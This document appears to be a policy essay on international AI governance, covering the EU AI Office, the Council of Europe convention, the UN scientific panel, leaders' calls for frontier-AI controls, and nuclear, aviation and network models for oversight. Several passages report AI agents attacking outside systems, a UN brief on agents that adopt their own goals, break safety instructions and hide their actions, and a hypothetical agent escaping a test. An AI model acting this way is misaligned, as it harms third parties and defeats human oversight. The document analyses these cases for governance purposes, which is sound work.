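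When the Commission chooses an outside expert to evaluate a model, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule protects against conflicts of interest, but it could make hiring harder by counting against some of the most experienced private evaluators, who learned by testing unreleased models for the companies that built them.

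### Should one body both test and punish?

The case for combining testing and enforcement in one body is that a test result can lead directly to action. If the AI Office found that a model could attack power grids, it would not have to persuade another authority that the finding was sound. The people who understood the problem could help decide what the company had to fix. A combined body also can't lose access to a model because the developer is annoyed with it.

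The usual argument for separation, familiar from the German debate, is that it encourages companies to be candid. Mätzler described the Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative", but once every answer can become evidence, companies have a reason to give shorter answers and review them more carefully.

OpenAI's record complicates this argument. It failed to report the RubyGems incident in May, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the absence of penalties did not guarantee candour. In July, still before the fining powers began, it did notify the EU of the Hugging Face attack, according to Euractiv. Two incidents involving one company cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that companies disclose what they expect to become public anyway, regardless of who asks. Developers also have commercial reasons to be open with the UK institute, and those reasons would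 remain even if another body could fine them.

A better argument for a separate institute is that it can act faster, as Britain's early start showed. Even now, the Office must consult the member states' board before it evaluates a model, and its requests for access must state a legal basis, give reasons and set a deadline. These steps protect companies from arbitrary demands but take time.

Scientific independence is harder to judge. A regulator's researchers don't need to stay on good terms with companies to get access, but they may hesitate to publish a result that weakens an open case or suggests an earlier decision was wrong. The Commission also handles trade relations with the United States, whose government objects to foreign regulation of its AI companies. An inconvenient finding about an American model could easily become part of a larger trade negotiation.

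The tester should probably be a separate body that can use the regulator's power to get access to models. EU law already allows something close to this, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation and demand access to the model on their behalf. A public laboratory could do that work if it had its own budget and the right to publish its methods. It would give its findings to the Office and have no say over penalties. Companies would still be guarded with the laboratory because they would know the Office would see its findings. But they could no longer block a test by refusing to take part, and the laboratory would not depend on their goodwill.

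## Treaties, the United Nations and proposals for a stronger body

The EU can enforce the AI Act only against companies that do business in its market, and governments have built nothing comparable at the international level. The first binding treaty on AI is not yet in force, and the United Nations' new AI bodies can advise governments but can't regulate anyone. After AI agents attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries signed a call for stronger controls and a possible new international institution. The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, were not among the first signatories.

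### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Finextra's *Governments sign up to Council of Europe AI framework convention* lists 11 non-member countries that helped negotiate the text, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Mexico. China did not take part in the negotiations.

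The convention binds governments and applies to companies only through national law. Each party promises that public authorities, and private firms acting on their behalf, will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI (Council of Europe, 2024). If a welfare office uses an AI system to decide whose benefits to stop, the government must make sure that claimants can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. It must also have measures to assess and reduce the system's risks, and "where appropriate" it must require tests before anyone uses the system.

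The duties are looser for private companies acting on their own account, such as the developer whose new model might help hackers. Each party must address the risks, but can do so by either applying the convention's principles to companies or taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the principles, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. A developer could therefore face strict duties in one country and almost none in another, even though both governments comply with the convention.

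The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it when they are protecting their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever kind of organisation does the work. "Blanket" slightly overstates it, because governments that use the exemption must still respect international law. But the convention doesn't give any outside body the power to decide whether a government has used the exemption honestly. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, doubted that anyone could enforce the convention because the whole text was so broad and full of caveats.

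The convention's exemption for research is better drafted than the one in the EU's AI Act. The convention does not cover AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A test that gives an agent open access to the internet might well meet that condition, even if the developer never intended the agent to interact with anyone else's systems.

Each government mostly enforces the treaty on itself. A party must set up an independent domestic body with enough power, expertise and money to oversee compliance. It must also report to the other parties within two years. Governments settle disputes by negotiation, and any party can leave with about three months' notice. This is weaker than EU law but stronger than a summit declaration, because a government that stops complying has to break a treaty or formally withdraw from it.

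None of these duties applies yet. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU became the first to ratify on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but it is not a member state. Albania's signature in June brought the number of signatories to 21, and the Dutch Treaty Database listed no second ratification in late October. Even if four more governments, including three member states, had ratified on 10 December, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

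The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. The Trump administration has shown little interest in international rules on AI, so ratification looks unlikely before 2029. China can't join until the convention is in force, and every party would then have to agree to invite it. GPAI's consensus rule gives its members a similar veto.

The convention could still achieve much of its purpose without either country, because Norway, for example, doesn't need American consent to regulate its own welfare offices. But it offers much less protection against a dangerous frontier model. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI, and releasing a model is mostly a commercial decision.

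### A scientific panel for every country

The UN has the widest membership of any body in this field, including both the United States and China. In September 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled the terms on 26 August 2025. It did so without a vote, according to the record of its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). A July 2025 draft limited both bodies to non-military AI.

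The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The United Nations says they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. That independence makes the panel closer to the study group that Canada and France proposed in 2018 than GPAI ever was. Like the climate panel that inspired their plan, it assesses existing research and doesn't test models itself.

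Governments have less control over the UN's AI panel than over the climate panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and can publish short briefs in between. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the AI panel ran, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence.

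Oweke thinks this freedom makes the panel easier for governments to ignore, because they find it harder to dismiss a summary they have argued over and approved. He also doubts that the panel is fully insulated from industry, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The resolution didn't explain how the panel should write its rules of procedure, because governments couldn't agree on detailed ones. But AI changes every few months, and a slow, fully negotiated assessment would be out of date before it appeared, so speed seems worth some loss of political backing.

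The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its main warning was that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to a Reuters article in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The *Preliminary Report* also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

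Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI. It builds on the definitions of the OECD and the EU, but in his view it moves further from the people who design and train the systems. He is right that this is inconsistent with the panel's own finding that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, but a definition alone rarely determines who is responsible. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, also defines AI as a machine that infers outputs from inputs, but a later article requires governments to ensure accountability for the harm it does.

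On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to the panel's summary of the findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

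The brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is fast for a UN body. It was an unedited advance version, and according to Oweke, briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel has no right to inspect a company's systems, so it depends on what developers and outside investigators choose to publish.

The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss the panel's findings, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Neither body can require anything of a state or a company, which is probably the main reason governments could set them up without a vote. Both can be judged by whether governments cite the panel's work when they write rules.

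### Two assessments with the same chair

When the UN panel started work, governments already had the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
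|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 experts from all regions | 100 experts for the 2025 edition |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI in seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and ways to reduce the risks |
| Role of governments | The General Assembly set the terms, and members serve independently | 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated representatives |
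| Timing | Annual reports, with briefs in between | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, with shorter updates |

DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the numbers of authors and nominations. Governments' nominees contributed but did not have the final say. The chair had ultimate responsibility for the text of the interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

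The Safety Report is more useful to an official who needs to know what a new model might do, because it covers fewer topics in more depth. The UN panel has a better claim to speak for countries that have no frontier developers and care more about jobs, schools or farming. Agreement between the two on a risk is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the same scientist leads both and they summarise much of the same research.

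### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, giving China a forum of its own. The United States is unlikely to join it, just as China is unlikely to join GPAI. The organisation could still matter without American help, because many of its African and Asian signatories buy or download their AI from abroad, and Chinese developers supply the best open-weight models. If China offered those countries training and technical support through the organisation, its standards for testing and labelling might spread with the models.

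In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Only two governments have to agree, and together they have authority over most frontier developers. But the talks exclude every other country, and the two sides have published no shared rules for testing or release.

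The incident channel may be the more valuable part. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and started attacking a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might suspect a deliberate attack. A quick call explaining that it was an accident, and how to block the agent, could prevent retaliation. This requires no treaty, inspectors or agreement about how to regulate AI, but the company must tell its own government promptly, which American developers have had orders to do since October.

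### The call from Finland and Norway

Campaigners had asked for something more ambitious in September 2025, when the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* said the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to enact any. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any such limits.

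On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal by presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers, with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the number of countries at more than 30 by mid-October.

The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders make three requests:

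1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

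The first request, for mandatory testing, is odd because the leaders address it to companies, which can drop any testing rule they adopt. Testing is mandatory in the ordinary sense only if a government requires it, and the leaders don't promise to pass such laws. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which already has the power to make developers evaluate their models and open them to inspection. Most of the other signatories could do more in their own countries than the call commits them to.

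The second request is the most practical because governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident and on one reporting form without any new institution. The third is the boldest but also the most cautiously worded, since it is only a request that states "explore" the idea.

The list of first signatories is more diverse than GPAI's membership. Six of the 20 countries don't belong to the partnership: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But the list doesn't include Britain, France, Japan or South Korea, all of which have their own institutes. The call remained open to others, so the fact that a government didn't sign at the launch doesn't prove that it objected.

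The most visible follow-up so far is a voluntary pledge. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something serious goes wrong. The pledge took seven weeks, which is quick for diplomacy, and covers much of what the leaders had asked for, but it still lets each company decide what counts as a sufficient test.

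### What a nuclear or aviation model would need

People who propose an international AI institution usually model it on an existing one. The two most common models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), through which governments agree on safety standards for flying.

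Each country declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors then compare these records with what they find, using seals, cameras and samples. In AI, the nearest equivalent to nuclear material is the specialised chips that developers use for training, which are expensive, physical and hard to hide in large numbers.

A rough calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 such chips, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Californian and South Korean laws, would take

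10^26 / (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds

or about 96 days. A building that draws enough power for 30,000 chips for three months is hard to conceal. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing, because a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. They would have to see records of the work, which developers regard as trade secrets and governments may regard as military ones.

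AI models are much harder to track after training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Unlike plutonium, it can be copied by anyone with access to it, and a developer can make the copy more capable with far less computing power than the original training run needed. A nuclear-style agency could detect large training runs, but it couldn't keep track of the models they produce.

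The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the most powerful states, where AI inspections would matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they offer. An AI agency on the same terms would exempt the two countries with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, from full inspections. They would accept such inspections only if each feared the other's AI more than it feared foreign inspectors in its own data centres.

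Aviation is a more modest model. Governments agree on standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), each country's own authority applies them, and ICAO audits the authorities. ICAO doesn't certify or ground aircraft itself. If an authority does its job badly, other countries can bar the airlines it oversees from landing.

For AI, this would mean that the US centre, for example, tested American models to an international standard, while auditors from other countries checked the quality of its tests. The auditors would need to read the centre's records and perhaps watch it repeat a sample of tests but, as with mutual recognition, no unreleased model would have to leave the country. The United States and China might each accept such an arrangement if their own centre issued the certificates.

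The approach has two serious gaps. Aviation authorities agree on how to test a wing, while members of the network of institutes still disagree about where a test of an AI model should begin. And a country can turn back an aircraft at its border but can't easily stop its citizens from downloading an open-weight model, so refusing certification would put pressure mainly on companies that sell access to closed models.

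Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, says aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offer useful practices, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. She adds that these practices may not be enough as AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

The Finnish and Norwegian idea of convening states when a model reaches a capability threshold needs another kind of verification, because someone has to establish that the model has reached it. Suppose the threshold is completing a simulated attack in at least half of all attempts. One institute runs the test ten times and gets four successes, and another gets six. With ten attempts and a true rate near one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so both results are consistent with the same true rate, but only the second would trigger a meeting. The institution would need an agreed test with many more attempts, an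 agreed tester and access to the model. For an American or Chinese developer's model, access would require permission from a government that may not want the meeting.

### The case for a distributed network

Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing and independent evaluation but has doubts about a central institution. He argues that the shortage of people outside the companies who can test frontier AI is the more urgent problem. A new global body would have the same shortage, and would depend on companies for the evidence it needed to challenge them.

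Komaitis's model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops the technical standards, others allocate addresses in each region, and another coordinates domain names. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, experts in the United States set up a centre to coordinate responses to such attacks. Countries, companies and universities built their own teams, which a forum called FIRST began to connect in 1990, and the centre did not become a world authority. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in the same way, with common standards, safe channels for sensitive information, accreditation and controlled access to models.

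One advantage of this plan is that much of it already exists. The network of institutes has run joint tests and published guidance, and a country can add an institute without anyone else's approval. Komaitis adds that local researchers would notice problems that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss.

The analogy fails on access, however. A university hit by the Morris worm in 1988 could examine its computers because it owned them, but an AI institute doesn't own the model it wants to test, and a developer could refuse a hundred competent institutes as easily as one. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was and includes access in his list, but distributing expertise doesn't give a developer or its government a reason to grant access.

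A distributed system requires the least from the great powers. The United States already belongs to the network, and Chinese laboratories could join individual projects without their government becoming a member. Without either country, the other institutes could still test open-weight models, study how AI works in local languages and share information about incidents, but they would get access to the most capable closed models only after release.

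### Middle powers first

Middle powers, countries that don't lead in AI but have money, expertise or large markets, could also coordinate among themselves before seeking a global agreement. Supporters see little point in waiting for the United States and China, which they expect to take a common position more seriously than 30 separate ones. Sceptics reply that middle powers can't regulate models they don't build, and that a common position would change little without leverage.

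Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The region's ministers also adopted a statement about relying too heavily on a few providers for critical digital services. Such reliance also affects AI safety, because the more a country depends on an American provider, the less able it is to refuse a model that the provider won't submit for testing.

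Middle powers have leverage mostly because their governments are large customers. A group of them could agree that their hospitals, ministries and armed forces would use a frontier model only if its developer had let an independent institute test it before release. They could adopt this rule through their own purchasing policies, without a treaty or a new agency. A foreign government would find it hard to call this regulation, since any customer may decide what to buy.

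A developer could still refuse and give up the sales, or reserve its most capable model for American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The rule would also leave private companies and criminals free to use untested open-weight models. It would work best if the EU took part, because the Commission could use its legal powers against a developer that stayed out but kept selling in Europe. The EU and several of its largest members would have to want to confront that developer.
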